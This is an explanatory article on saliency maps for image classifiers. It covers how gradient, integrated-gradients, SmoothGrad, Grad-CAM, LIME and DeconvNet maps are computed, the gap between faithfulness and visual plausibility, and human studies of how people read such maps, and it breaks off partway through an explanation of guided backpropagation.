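# Can people judge saliency maps? Visual appeal and faithfulness in explanations of image classifiers

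## What does a saliency map show, and what would make it a good one?

A saliency map shows how much each part of an input mattered to a model's output, according to the method that produced the map. For an image classifier, the input is a photograph and the map is usually a heat map laid over it, with brighter areas marking the pixels that mattered more. Saliency maps are also called sensitivity maps or attribution maps. The best-known methods date from 2013 to 2017, and researchers still use them. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (November 2026), an audit of mammogram classifiers, examines two of them, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM.

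### From a photograph to a score

An image classifier takes in the colour values of an image's pixels and returns a class score, written $S_c$ for class $c$, for every class it can recognise. The class with the highest score is the classifier's answer. A final step called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. *Saliency Maps*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's online textbook on interpretable machine learning, gives some typical outputs from VGG-16, a network trained to tell 1,000 classes apart, including 35% "greyhound" for a photograph of a dog, 50% "soup bowl" for a bowl of ramen, and 70% "eel" for an octopus. These probabilities don't show which part of the picture produced them.

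A toy classifier makes the problem concrete. Suppose its score for "dog" is

$$\text{dog score} = 0.2 \times \text{dog} + 0.7 \times \text{grass} + 0.1 \times \text{collar tag}$$

where each feature is 1 if it is in the picture and 0 if it is not. A photograph of a dog with a collar tag, standing on a lawn, has all three features and scores 1.0. Seven tenths of that comes from the lawn. Nobody needs a map to find this out, because the weights are there to read. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from the same kind of case: when a score is a weighted sum of pixels, the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network has no such list. Its score is a highly non-linear function of the image, so the effect of one pixel depends on the others. Map methods are different ways of getting something like "0.2, 0.7, 0.1" out of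 a function that is too tangled to read directly.

### How the methods draw a map

The most direct approach is to cover part of the photograph and run the classifier again. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across test images and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and the top answer became "tennis ball". An occlusion map plots these drops over the image, where they form a broad, blurry patch. In the toy example, hiding the grass lowers the score from 1.0 to 0.3, while hiding the dog lowers it only to 0.8. Bau (2024) points out in the lecture notes *Salience Maps* that one map needs hundreds of runs of the network, and that the choice of a grey square over, say, a blurred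 circle is arbitrary.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, turned covering-up into a small statistical fit. Their method, LIME, cuts the photograph into superpixels, which are patches of adjoining, similar pixels. It makes many copies of the photograph with random patches greyed out and records the classifier's output $f(z)$ for each copy $z$. Then it fits a linear model $g$ that predicts this output from $z'$, the list of patches still present, by minimising

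$$\sum \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big)$$

Here $D$ is the distance between the copy and the original $x$, and $\sigma$ sets how fast a copy's weight falls with distance, so copies close to the original count most. A cap on the number of patches (ten, in the paper's image example) keeps the explanation short. The resulting map shows the chosen patches in full colour and everything else in grey. Explaining one prediction of Google's Inception network took around ten minutes in 2016. LIME can also only explain a prediction by pointing to parts of the image. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no choice of patches can explain.

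The plain gradient is much faster. Simonyan and colleagues computed how much the class score would change if each pixel changed by a tiny amount:

$$M_c(x) = \left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}\right|$$

Each pixel in the saliency map shows the largest value across the three colour channels. These values come from the derivatives of the curved function $S_c$. The justification is that close to any one photograph, $S_c$ resembles a weighted sum with the derivatives as its weights. A single backward pass through the network computes all the derivatives. The map looks like scattered bright specks, usually denser around the object. Molnar's chapter compares two such maps to the afterimage left by looking at the sun.

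Gradients can also miss a cause entirely. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1 the output climbs from 0 to 1, and after that it stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is therefore zero and $x$ gets no credit, even though $x$ is the only reason that the output is not 0. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a neutral baseline image $x'$, normally all black, moves in a straight line to the real photograph, and accumulates the gradients on the way:

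$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

$F$ is the network's output and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the photograph. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average gradient is ½ and the distance is 2, so $x$ correctly receives a credit of 1. In general, the credits of all pixels add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. Between 20 and 300 gradient computations approximate the integral well enough.

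Integrated gradients maps are still speckled, but the specks sit more tightly on the object and its outlines. Some of that sharpness may come from the photograph. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, observed that multiplying by pixel values, as the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ does when the baseline is black, can copy an edge in the picture into the map. The multiplication also gives every black pixel a score of zero, so a black ball on a white background stays dark on the map however heavily the classifier relied on it.

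Sundararajan and colleagues defended their method with axioms, conditions that any fair division of the score should meet. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers found counterexamples to the original claims of uniqueness, and it supplies new sets of axioms that do single the method out within a class of methods. The method's mathematical basis is better than it was in 2017, but axioms of this kind constrain the arithmetic and don't require the picture to make sense to anybody.

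SmoothGrad, the method that Smilkov and colleagues introduced, deals with the specks. It adds random noise to the photograph, draws a gradient map, does this $n$ times and averages:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{1}^{n} M_c\big(x + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)\big)$$

The idea came from watching the gradient at a single pixel swing widely as the image changed too slightly for a person to notice, although the classifier's answer stayed the same. Averaging removes the swings, and the object stands out more cleanly. Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and found that using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. They chose these settings by looking at the maps, because they knew of no settled numerical test. A few pixels have gradients far above the rest, and unless the software caps these values when colouring the map, the whole map may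 come out almost black.

Grad-CAM stops short of the pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, work with the last convolutional layer of a network, which holds a stack of small grids called feature maps. Each grid $A^k$ records where in the picture one learned pattern occurs. The method averages the gradient of the class score $y^c$ over the $Z$ cells of each grid to get a weight, adds up the weighted grids and discards negative values:

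$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big)$$

In VGG-16 the result is a grid of only 14 by 14 cells. Stretched over the photograph, it becomes a soft glowing blob. (DeconvNet and guided backpropagation, two relatives of the plain gradient, go to the other extreme and produce fine, drawing-like detail.)

On the toy classifier, all of these methods give grass, dog and tag credit in the proportions 7 to 2 to 1, provided that for Grad-CAM each feature has its own grid. On real networks, the methods can disagree. In Molnar's chapter, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad mark the dog and some of the area around the book in the greyhound photograph, while Grad-CAM marks only the book. Selvaraju and colleagues compared methods with occlusion maps on 2,510 photographs, using a rank correlation that is 1 when two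 maps order the regions identically and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Grad-CAM reached 0.254 and guided backpropagation 0.168. This result favours Grad-CAM, as they concluded, but 0.254 is still weak agreement between two explanations of the same network.

Saliency maps can disagree without any of them being wrong, because "how much a part mattered" can refer to several different quantities. A gradient measures sensitivity to a tiny change, integrated gradients divide up the difference in the classifier's output between the image and a black one, and occlusion measures the effect of covering part of the image with a grey patch. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, argue for this reason that no single metric can rank them all fairly. A viewer who does not know which quantity a map shows is at a disadvantage in judging it.

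### Four things that "good" can mean

Suppose the photograph of the dog on the lawn has two saliency maps. Map A marks the dog and Map B marks the grass. Which map is better depends on what a map is supposed to do.

Both are legible, in that anyone can say what each one marks. SmoothGrad improves on the legibility of the plain gradient, but legibility is unrelated to whether a map is accurate. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that an explanation with hundreds of contributing features is of little use to a reader even if all its numbers are right.

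Map A is more plausible, meaning that it looks right to a person, usually because it marks what that person would have used. Many researchers consider this a virtue. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, includes plausibility among the properties an explanation should have and describes it as agreement with human knowledge and intuition. *There is More to Attention* (2025) argues that measures of plausibility should take precedence over other criteria because maps are meant for people to read. It scores maps by how well they match human gaze patterns.

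Map B is more faithful. A faithful map shows what the model used, and 0.7 of this model's score came from the grass. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI classifiers, requires a map to identify every region that substantially influences the output, and no others. By that strict standard, even B is incomplete, because the dog contributed 0.2. Faithfulness is better treated as a matter of degree. Selvaraju and colleagues noted that a fully faithful explanation of a network might have to describe the entire network, which no one could take in.

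Usefulness is how much seeing the map improves a person's measured performance on a task, so it depends on the task. For example, B should be more helpful for predicting how the classifier will label a photograph of a dog on a beach, but A should be more helpful if the person only has to find the dog.

A saliency map can help people without accurately reflecting how the model works. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives an example from text classification, in which a system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when the highlights looked sensible, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights by design have no connection with how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg admit that the case is artificial, but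 they point out that any correlation between nice-looking explanations and correct answers will have some of the same effect.

### Where the distinction comes from

Researchers working with images knew by 2016 that being faithful to the model can conflict with appealing to the reader. Selvaraju and colleagues wrote that year that a more faithful visualisation is typically less interpretable. In *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, Herman (2017) distinguished descriptive explanations from persuasive ones. A descriptive explanation matches the underlying model as closely as that type of explanation allows, while a persuasive one gives up some of the match to suit the user's preferences, knowledge or patience. People understand and trust models that fit their expectations, so Herman worried that when a user misunderstands the problem, tests based on that user's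 opinion can favour explanations that contain the same mistake. Herman also worried that this bias accumulates as journals publish the favoured explanations and other researchers imitate them. To keep the two aims apart, Herman suggested building and checking the descriptive version before anyone adapts it for readers.

Herman's term "persuasive" covers both simplification and agreement with expectations, so it combines legibility and plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg, who work on language models, separated readability, plausibility and faithfulness, and most later papers cite their wording. They define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. They regard a plausible but unfaithful explanation as possibly the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with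 a convincing but false account of the model's reasons. Their follow-up paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), adds that the person receiving an explanation wants to understand the decision, not to be persuaded that it was correct. On that view, designing for plausibility is itself an ethical problem.

Jacovi and Goldberg's best-known rule is that human judgement should play no part in evaluating faithfulness. They argue that a person who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. This seems right for someone who has only the explanation, but too strong for someone who can also edit the picture and run the model again, since that person can catch an unfaithful map without understanding the whole network. Jacovi and Goldberg also urged researchers to ask how faithful a method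 is for a given model and kind of input, rather than whether it is faithful. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (October 2026) adopts both this idea of degrees and their distinction between faithfulness and plausibility.

In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method. One in three supported its method with only anecdotal evidence, such as a few examples that looked reasonable.

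### Why the picture and the map are not enough

A second toy classifier has the first two weights swapped: 0.7 for the dog, 0.2 for the grass and 0.1 for the tag. It also gives the photograph of the dog on the lawn a score of 1.0. Map A is faithful to this classifier but not to the first. A viewer who sees the photograph, the answer "dog", the score and map A cannot tell which classifier is running, because all four are the same in both cases. Most viewers will favour map A, and if most classifiers do rely on the animal, they will often be right. Even then, their confidence comes from a belief about classifiers in general, not from the map.

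The two classifiers do give different scores for a photograph of the dog on a beach. The grass feature is 0 there, so the classifier that relies on grass scores 0.3, while the other scores 0.8.

Trained networks pose the same difficulty. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, trained several vision networks to predict how authentic people would judge an image to be, then drew maps with Grad-CAM, LIME and pixel masking. Although the networks predicted the ratings well, Re Depaolini and Hasson concluded that the maps did not identify the cues behind people's judgements.

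The same gap makes strange maps hard to interpret. If a method produces map B, with its bright lawn and dark dog, the method may have failed, or it may have correctly shown how a bad classifier works. Nauta and colleagues cite several earlier papers that make this point, and add that people cannot tell which has happened just by looking at the map. Smilkov and colleagues had a similar problem with their specks, which could have been an artefact of the gradient or a sign that the network really did depend on scattered pixels. Eight years later, *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still described the question as uncertain.

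Wang and Wang showed that a faithful map can fail a test of plausibility completely. They used a linear model that classifies handwritten digits, where multiplying each pixel by its weight gives the correct contributions by definition. Their test was the pointing game, which counts how often the brightest point of a map falls inside a box that a person has drawn around the object. The maps scored 100%. Wang and Wang then raised the weight of the top left corner pixel by the same amount for all ten digits. This raised all ten scores equally, so the model's answers did not change and its accuracy stayed at 79.51%. The maps were as faithful as before, but their pointing game score fell to 0%. One can fairly object that a pixel that raises all ten scores equally plays no part in choosing between them, which shows again that a map of a score differs from a map of a decision. Even so, the drop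 in the maps' pointing game score came entirely from the change to the model.

A well-known case shows that a strange-looking map of a real classifier can be accurate. PASCAL VOC is a public collection of photographs long used to compare image classifiers. According to *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020), about a fifth of its horse pictures carry a watermark in the lower left corner. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) drew maps for a classifier trained on the collection, one of an older type than deep networks, and found the map for "horse" brightest on this copyright tag. A viewer could reasonably have blamed the saliency method, but editing the photographs confirmed that the classifier relied on the tag. When the researchers erased it, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they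 pasted it onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the classifier labelled the picture "horse". Maps for a deep network tested on the same classes centred on the animal. Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, report that the organisers and entrants of the PASCAL competition had overlooked the tags for many years.

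## Can an ordinary observer read a saliency map?

Before viewers can question a saliency map, they have to work out what it marks. This is usually easy with the soft blob of a Grad-CAM map but can be hard with the specks of a plain gradient map. How easy a map is to read also depends on things that have little to do with the method, such as the colour scale, the size of the marked area and what the viewer thinks the map is meant to explain.

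### Reconstructed maps

DeconvNet and guided backpropagation produce reconstructed maps, which project a network's internal activity back into image form. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2021), in *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification*, describe how DeconvNet does this. As the network processes a photograph, it repeatedly shrinks its feature maps by keeping only the largest value in each small window, and DeconvNet records the position of each value kept. DeconvNet then works backward through the layers, returning values to those positions and filling the gaps with zeros. It next discards negative values and applies the network's learned filters, flipped vertically and horizontally. Repeating these steps produces an image the size of the photograph. Guided backpropagation follows the ordinary gradient but also discards negative values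 as it works backward.

Little research has tested the complaint that an average observer cannot read saliency maps. Tjoa and Guan (2019), in *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, list several dozen explanation methods and mark the ones that came with a study of human subjects. Grad-CAM and LIME are marked, but DeconvNet, guided backpropagation and two other methods for inverting a network's internal activity are not. Their description of DeconvNet even goes against the complaint. They worry that raw feature maps may be too distorted to interpret, but they describe a DeconvNet reconstruction as a slightly blurred version of the original that the eye can make out, though they doubt what anyone should do with it.

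Other researchers have found reconstructed maps more pleasant to look at than plain gradients. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, compared the three methods by eye on a photograph of a tabby cat. The plain gradient was very noisy. DeconvNet gave a recognisable picture with an odd texture over it, and guided backpropagation gave a cleaner one with some of the background gone. Ayyar and colleagues, also judging by eye, found guided backpropagation only slightly sharper than the plain gradient.

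A cleaner saliency map doesn't necessarily mark what people look at. Ayyar and colleagues retrained VGG-16 to recognise styles of Mexican architecture and compared its maps for 284 images with where people looked when doing the same task. The average correlation was 0.40 for Grad-CAM, 0.24 for the plain gradient and 0.08 for guided backpropagation. On a second measure of similarity, guided backpropagation scored higher than the plain gradient (0.57 against 0.50), so the study doesn't show which is closer to human attention.

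Observers seem able to recognise the objects in a reconstructed map, so the complaint that such maps are hard to read is more convincing when it concerns what they mean. In *Salient Deconvolutional Networks*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) wrote that the meaning of DeconvNet pictures was not entirely clear because the method is based on rules of thumb. An observer may see a crisp image of a cat and still not know what the crispness implies about the classifier.

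Research on feature visualisations, a related type of picture, suggests that some of the difficulty comes from what the network responds to, and not only from how the picture is drawn. A feature visualisation is a computer-generated image designed to activate one part of a network as strongly as possible. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) tested how well people could use such images to work out what that part responds to, and found ordinary photographs more helpful. For some parts of the network, participants answered all ten questions correctly with either type of image, and these parts seemed to respond to clear parts of objects. Some of the hardest parts seemed to respond to features that match no common human concept.

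### Naming the class

Selvaraju and colleagues tested whether people could tell which class a map was for. They took PASCAL VOC photographs that contained exactly two labelled kinds of object, such as a horse and a person, and drew each map for one of the two classes. They showed the maps to 43 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked which of the two classes each map depicted. The test covered 90 pairs of image and class, and compared maps from DeconvNet and guided backpropagation with the same maps multiplied, pixel by pixel, by a Grad-CAM map.

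Workers named the right class for 53.33% of the DeconvNet pictures and 44.44% of the guided backpropagation pictures, where guessing would give 50%. Multiplying by Grad-CAM raised the figures to 60.37% and 61.23%. Selvaraju and colleagues remarked that guided backpropagation did worse than DeconvNet even though its pictures are more attractive. The low scores make sense, because both kinds of map stay almost the same whichever class they are for, so a viewer who sees a horse and its rider in equal detail can't tell which one the map is meant to explain.

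Even in the best result, almost four in ten answers were wrong. The test cannot show how many of these errors came from viewers misreading the maps, because a map that marks the rider when it should mark the horse will mislead even someone who reads it correctly. The test also left out the ordinary Grad-CAM heat map, the form most people see.

### Adding a picture of what the network encodes

A heat map highlights a region of an image but doesn't show how the classifier interpreted it. Giulivi, Carman and Boracchi (2022) illustrate this in *Perception Visualization* with a photograph that a classifier labelled "cat", although a person might have expected "laundry basket". The Grad-CAM maps for the two classes are practically identical, so a viewer can look at both and still not know why the classifier labelled the photograph "cat".

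Their method combines a heat map with a reconstruction. The classifier was ResNet-50, a widely used network whose last convolutional layer reduces a photograph to a 7 by 7 grid with 2,048 numbers in each cell. Giulivi and colleagues trained a second network, the decoder, to rebuild the photograph from those numbers alone. They scored each attempt on its pixel values, on its visual structure, and on whether ResNet-50 encoded the rebuilt picture in the same way as the original. The third score discourages the decoder from simply repainting the photograph regardless of what the classifier had encoded. The final picture is

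$$p_c = (1-m_c) + m_c\,y$$

where $y$ is the reconstruction and $m_c$ is the Grad-CAM map for class $c$, scaled from 0 to 1. Where the map is 0 the picture is white, and where it is 1 the reconstruction appears in full. In one example, the classifier had mistaken a neon sign for a television, and the picture showed a rectangular object resembling a screen.

To test whether people could use these pictures, the researchers ran an online survey with 30 photographs, of which the classifier had labelled 16 correctly and 14 incorrectly. Respondents saw each photograph with an explanation and tried to pick the classifier's answer from four classes, which normally included the object in the photograph. They could also choose "I just can't tell". Of the 98 respondents, 58 saw Grad-CAM explanations and 40 saw Perception Visualization explanations. They came from the mailing lists of graduate courses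 related to machine learning, so they were not lay observers.

| | Classifier wrong | Classifier right |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 8.3% | 95.9% |
| Perception Visualization | 35.0% | 75.5% |

The percentages show how often respondents identified the classifier's answer. Random choice among the four classes would give 25%. Respondents with Grad-CAM did far worse than that when the classifier was wrong, presumably because they named the object they could see in the photograph and the map gave them little reason to choose another class.

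Perception Visualization was a clear improvement on those photographs, but part of the gain may not come from reading the reconstruction. If a murky picture only led respondents to give up the obvious answer and guess, their accuracy would still rise from 8.3% towards 25%. Only the ten points or so above 25% must reflect information about the mistake. When the classifier was right, the new pictures made people less accurate, which Giulivi and colleagues attribute to the pictures' lower visual clarity. More people also abandoned that version of the survey, perhaps for the same reason, and those who finished it may have been better at the task.

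Over all 30 photographs, the two methods have nearly equal success rates, about 55% for Grad-CAM and 57% for Perception Visualization. With the success rates in the table, Perception Visualization leads to more correct answers overall only if the classifier is wrong on more than about 43% of the images. That suits its intended use, in which an engineer reviews known mistakes. For other uses, Giulivi and colleagues recommend showing both.

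### Does the map fit the object?

Someone looking at a heat map of a dog usually begins by checking whether the bright area fits the dog. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, studied this step separately from any judgement about the model. They recruited 90 people, 41 of them college students and the rest from the recruitment site Prolific. For each of 60 Grad-CAM maps, participants saw the photograph with the object outlined and nine versions of the map in different display settings, and selected all the versions that captured the object well. Participants were told to choose versions whose bright regions mostly covered the object, mostly stayed inside it and included its most characteristic parts.

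A third of the participants saw binary masks, in which each part of the photograph is either marked or not. Another third saw contour lines like those on a hiking map, and the rest saw ordinary heat maps. Zhao and colleagues also varied how the maps missed the object. If $S$ is the bright region and $G$ the outlined object, three ratios describe the fit:

$$\text{share of object covered}=\frac{|S\cap G|}{|G|},\qquad \text{share of map inside}=\frac{|S\cap G|}{|S|},\qquad \text{IoU}=\frac{|S\cap G|}{|S\cup G|}$$

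Intersection over union (IoU) is a standard score for overlap. Suppose the object fills 16 squares of a grid. A map that marks all 16 and another 48 around them has an IoU of 16/64, or 0.25. A map that marks only 4 squares, all inside the object, has an IoU of 4/16, which is also 0.25. A map that overshoots the object can therefore get the same score as one that undershoots it.

Participants accepted an average of 3.59 of the nine versions when a map overshot and 2.41 when it undershot. This preference for overshooting maps was strongest for contours and heat maps. When a map overshot, participants accepted 4.24 versions drawn as contours and 3.90 drawn as heat maps, but only 2.63 drawn as binary masks. Viewers seem to excuse the dimmer parts of a map when its colours are graded. One map of a polar bear had a dark band across the animal's waist and a faint glow around its body. A participant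 who saw heat maps accepted six versions of it, while one who saw binary masks accepted three.

This tolerance for maps that overshoot the object can mislead viewers. For the toy classifier that gets most of its "dog" score from grass, a map might cover the dog and a wide stretch of lawn. Many viewers would accept it as a map of the dog, although the lawn matters most to the score. Zhao and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a model answers "grass" but a viewer, satisfied with how the map fits a beagle, concludes that the model will answer "beagle".

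The study also used entropy to measure how evenly the values in a map are spread. A map whose pixels are almost all very bright or very dark has low entropy, and one with many intermediate shades has high entropy. The main conclusion was that people favour nearly binary maps, but the support is uneven. In the first analysis, which counted accepted versions per map, the average effect of entropy was small compared with its margin of error (−0.479 ± 0.801), although it was stronger for overshooting maps, which spill over the object. The second analysis modelled each accepted or rejected version separately and found clear effects for binary masks and for contours. The most cautious reading is that people prefer simple maps when the map overshoots.

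Researchers sometimes assume such a preference and build it into a formula. *Calibrate to Interpret* (2022) asserts that smooth maps are easier to understand. It scores readability by splitting each map into foreground and background and adding up the changes between neighbouring pixels, so scattered spots score worse than a single patch. Calibrating a classifier, which means adjusting its probabilities to match how often it is right, improved this score for some map methods and left it unchanged for others. The paper concludes that the maps became more readable. They did become less fragmented, and the results of Zhao and colleagues make it plausible that some also became easier to read, but the paper did not test this with people.

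Display settings also affected viewers' judgments. For overshooting maps, viewers preferred a high cut-off, which hides weaker values and shrinks the visible patch. For undershooting maps, they preferred a low one. A designer can therefore make the same map look better or worse without recalculating it. Zhao and colleagues built a prototype that predicts how viewers will respond as the designer moves a slider. They intended it to help designers communicate, but it would work equally well for making a poor map look acceptable.

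The researchers chose only maps that were imperfect fits, because they expected no disagreement about obvious cases. All the maps came from Grad-CAM, so the results may not carry over to finely speckled maps.

### How strong does a mark look?

Someone who can see where a map is bright may still misjudge how bright it is. The best evidence on this comes from text, where a saliency map colours each word by its importance. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 150 short English review sentences, with words shaded in red, to 50 crowdworkers. The workers rated, from 1 to 7, how important one chosen word had been to a model that judges whether a review is positive or negative. In this first study, the researchers shaded the words at random to break any link between a word's colour and its meaning, so they could separate the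 influence of each on the ratings.

Colour had by far the largest effect on ratings, so people broadly understood the display. But ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. The rise probably occurred because longer words have larger coloured boxes. Words in longer sentences got lower ratings. Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings, which suggests that the workers were partly rating how important a word would have been to them rather than to the model. One worker gave a full stop a middling 3 despite its red shading, because they saw no reason for it to matter.

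Ratings also drifted upwards over the 150 sentences, as if people were still learning the scale. And they depended on how a word's shade ranked against the others in its sentence, so the same pink can look stronger beside paler words than beside a deep red.

Two further studies tested how general these effects are. One used German sentences, 25 participants and a fact-checking task. The other used English reviews again, but replaced the random shades with integrated gradients. Word length distorted the ratings in all three studies. The effect of sentence length and the drift over time appeared in both studies with random shades, while the effect of rank appeared in both English studies. Word position and capital letters mattered only in German, where writers capitalise every noun. Because the studies tested so many factors, effects that appeared in only one study deserve less confidence.

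These distortions arise after the map is computed, so they would affect a perfectly faithful map too. Schuff and colleagues tried two remedies. Replacing the shading with bar charts removed the influence of word length, which is consistent with the idea that the size of the coloured area caused it. Adjusting the colours to compensate for predicted misjudgements reduced the drift over time.

People may well make the same kind of error with photographs, though these experiments did not test them. The patches that LIME marks differ in size, and a large pale one may look more important than a small bright one. Viewers also have expectations about dogs and lawns, as the crowdworkers did about full stops. A viewer who thinks grass is irrelevant to recognising a dog may discount a bright lawn even when the map marks it correctly.

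### Why "dog", or why "husky"?

A viewer who sees exactly where a map is bright, and how bright, can still be misled if the map answers a different question from the one the viewer has in mind. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) sorts these questions along two axes. The first is the reference frame: a pointwise explanation gives the evidence for one class ("Why husky?"), while a contrastive explanation shows what separates two classes ("Why husky and not shih-tzu?"). The second is granularity, which runs from a single class such as "husky" to a group such as "dog".

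The brightest part of the right map can change with the question. Take two toy scores:

$$\text{husky}=0.6\times\text{muzzle}+0.3\times\text{blue eyes}$$
$$\text{shih-tzu}=0.6\times\text{muzzle}+0.3\times\text{long coat}$$

A photograph shows a dog with a muzzle and blue eyes but no long coat, so the classifier scores "husky" at 0.9 and the other class at 0.6. A pointwise map for "husky" is brightest on the muzzle, which contributes two thirds of that score. A contrastive map shows what contributes to the difference between the two scores. The muzzle adds the same amount to both and cancels out, so of the features in the photograph, only the blue eyes remain. Both maps correctly describe the same classifier. The corner pixel in Wang and Wang's digit model is an extreme case of the same effect.

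Most well-known methods, including Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, normally produce pointwise maps for a single class. Elisha and colleagues argue that users often want a comparison between classes, and that someone who doesn't know what a map is meant to explain may misinterpret it. In their example, a map highlights the texture of a dog's fur. The texture could be good evidence that the dog is a husky rather than a shih-tzu but useless for explaining why the animal is a dog rather than a cat, and an observer can't tell from the map alone which of these it is meant to explain.

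They also propose ways of checking that a map fits its question. To test a map that claims to explain why a classifier chose class $B$ over class $A$, they black out the highest-ranked 10% of pixels, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and track the difference between the two probabilities:

$$\text{CCS}=\text{AUC}_\alpha\big[f_A(x_\alpha)-f_B(x_\alpha)\big]$$

Here $x_\alpha$ is the photograph with a fraction $\alpha$ of its pixels blacked out, $f_A$ and $f_B$ are the probabilities of the two classes, and AUC is the area under the resulting curve. If the map highlights the pixels that favour $B$, blacking them out should quickly raise the probability of $A$ relative to that of $B$ and produce a high score. The measure depends only on the classifier's outputs, so it cannot show how often viewers confuse the questions.

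A caption stating the question would be an easy improvement, but the caption has to match the calculation. In the toy example, a pointwise map captioned "why husky and not shih-tzu?" would draw the viewer's attention to the muzzle, which both breeds have.

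## How can a map look convincing and say nothing about the model?

A caption can only help if the map depends on the classifier. If a method just returned a cleaned-up copy of each photograph, then given the dog on the lawn, it would draw the same crisp dog for the toy classifier that relies on grass and for the one that relies on the dog. Most viewers would find the drawing legible and plausible, but it would contain no information about either classifier. Nie and colleagues showed in 2018 that guided backpropagation and DeconvNet come close to copying the image in this way, and explained why.

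### Three rules for going back through a ReLU

The plain gradient, DeconvNet and guided backpropagation all start from a class score and pass a signal back through the network, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. They treat the ReLUs differently. Let $y$ be the number that entered a ReLU when the network processed the photograph, and $R$ the signal that arrives from the layer above on the way back. The signal $T$ that continues towards the pixels is

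$$T_{\text{gradient}}=\mathbb{1}[y>0]\,R,\qquad T_{\text{DeconvNet}}=\mathbb{1}[R>0]\,R,\qquad T_{\text{guided}}=\mathbb{1}[y>0]\,\mathbb{1}[R>0]\,R$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. With some numbers filled in:

| Input $y$ | Signal from above $R$ | Gradient | DeconvNet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
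| −3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| −3 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gradient rule blocks the signal at a ReLU with a negative input, because a slight change to that input would leave the output at zero. DeconvNet instead blocks negative signals, whatever the ReLU's input, and guided backpropagation blocks the signal in either case. A negative signal means that the class score would fall if the unit's output rose, so DeconvNet and guided backpropagation discard evidence against the class at every ReLU.

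### How guided backpropagation gives back the photograph

Nie and colleagues began with a small network that has learned nothing, because all its weights are random. It cuts the photograph $x$ into overlapping patches $y_j$ and compares each patch with $N$ filters $w_i$. It then applies a ReLU and adds up the results to get the score for class $c$:

$$S_c(x)=\sum_j\sum_i v^c_{ij}\,\text{ReLU}(w_i\cdot y_j)$$

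The product $w_i\cdot y_j$ multiplies matching values of filter and patch and adds them up. If it is positive, the patch switches the filter on. Every filter value and every weight $v^c_{ij}$ comes from a bell curve centred on zero, with standard deviation $s$. Under the guided backpropagation rule, the part of the map that belongs to patch $j$ is

$$\sum_i \max(v^c_{ij},0)\;\mathbb{1}[w_i\cdot y_j>0]\;w_i$$

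This is a weighted sum of the filters that the patch switched on. They prove in Theorem 1 that with enough filters, these sums add up to the original photograph.

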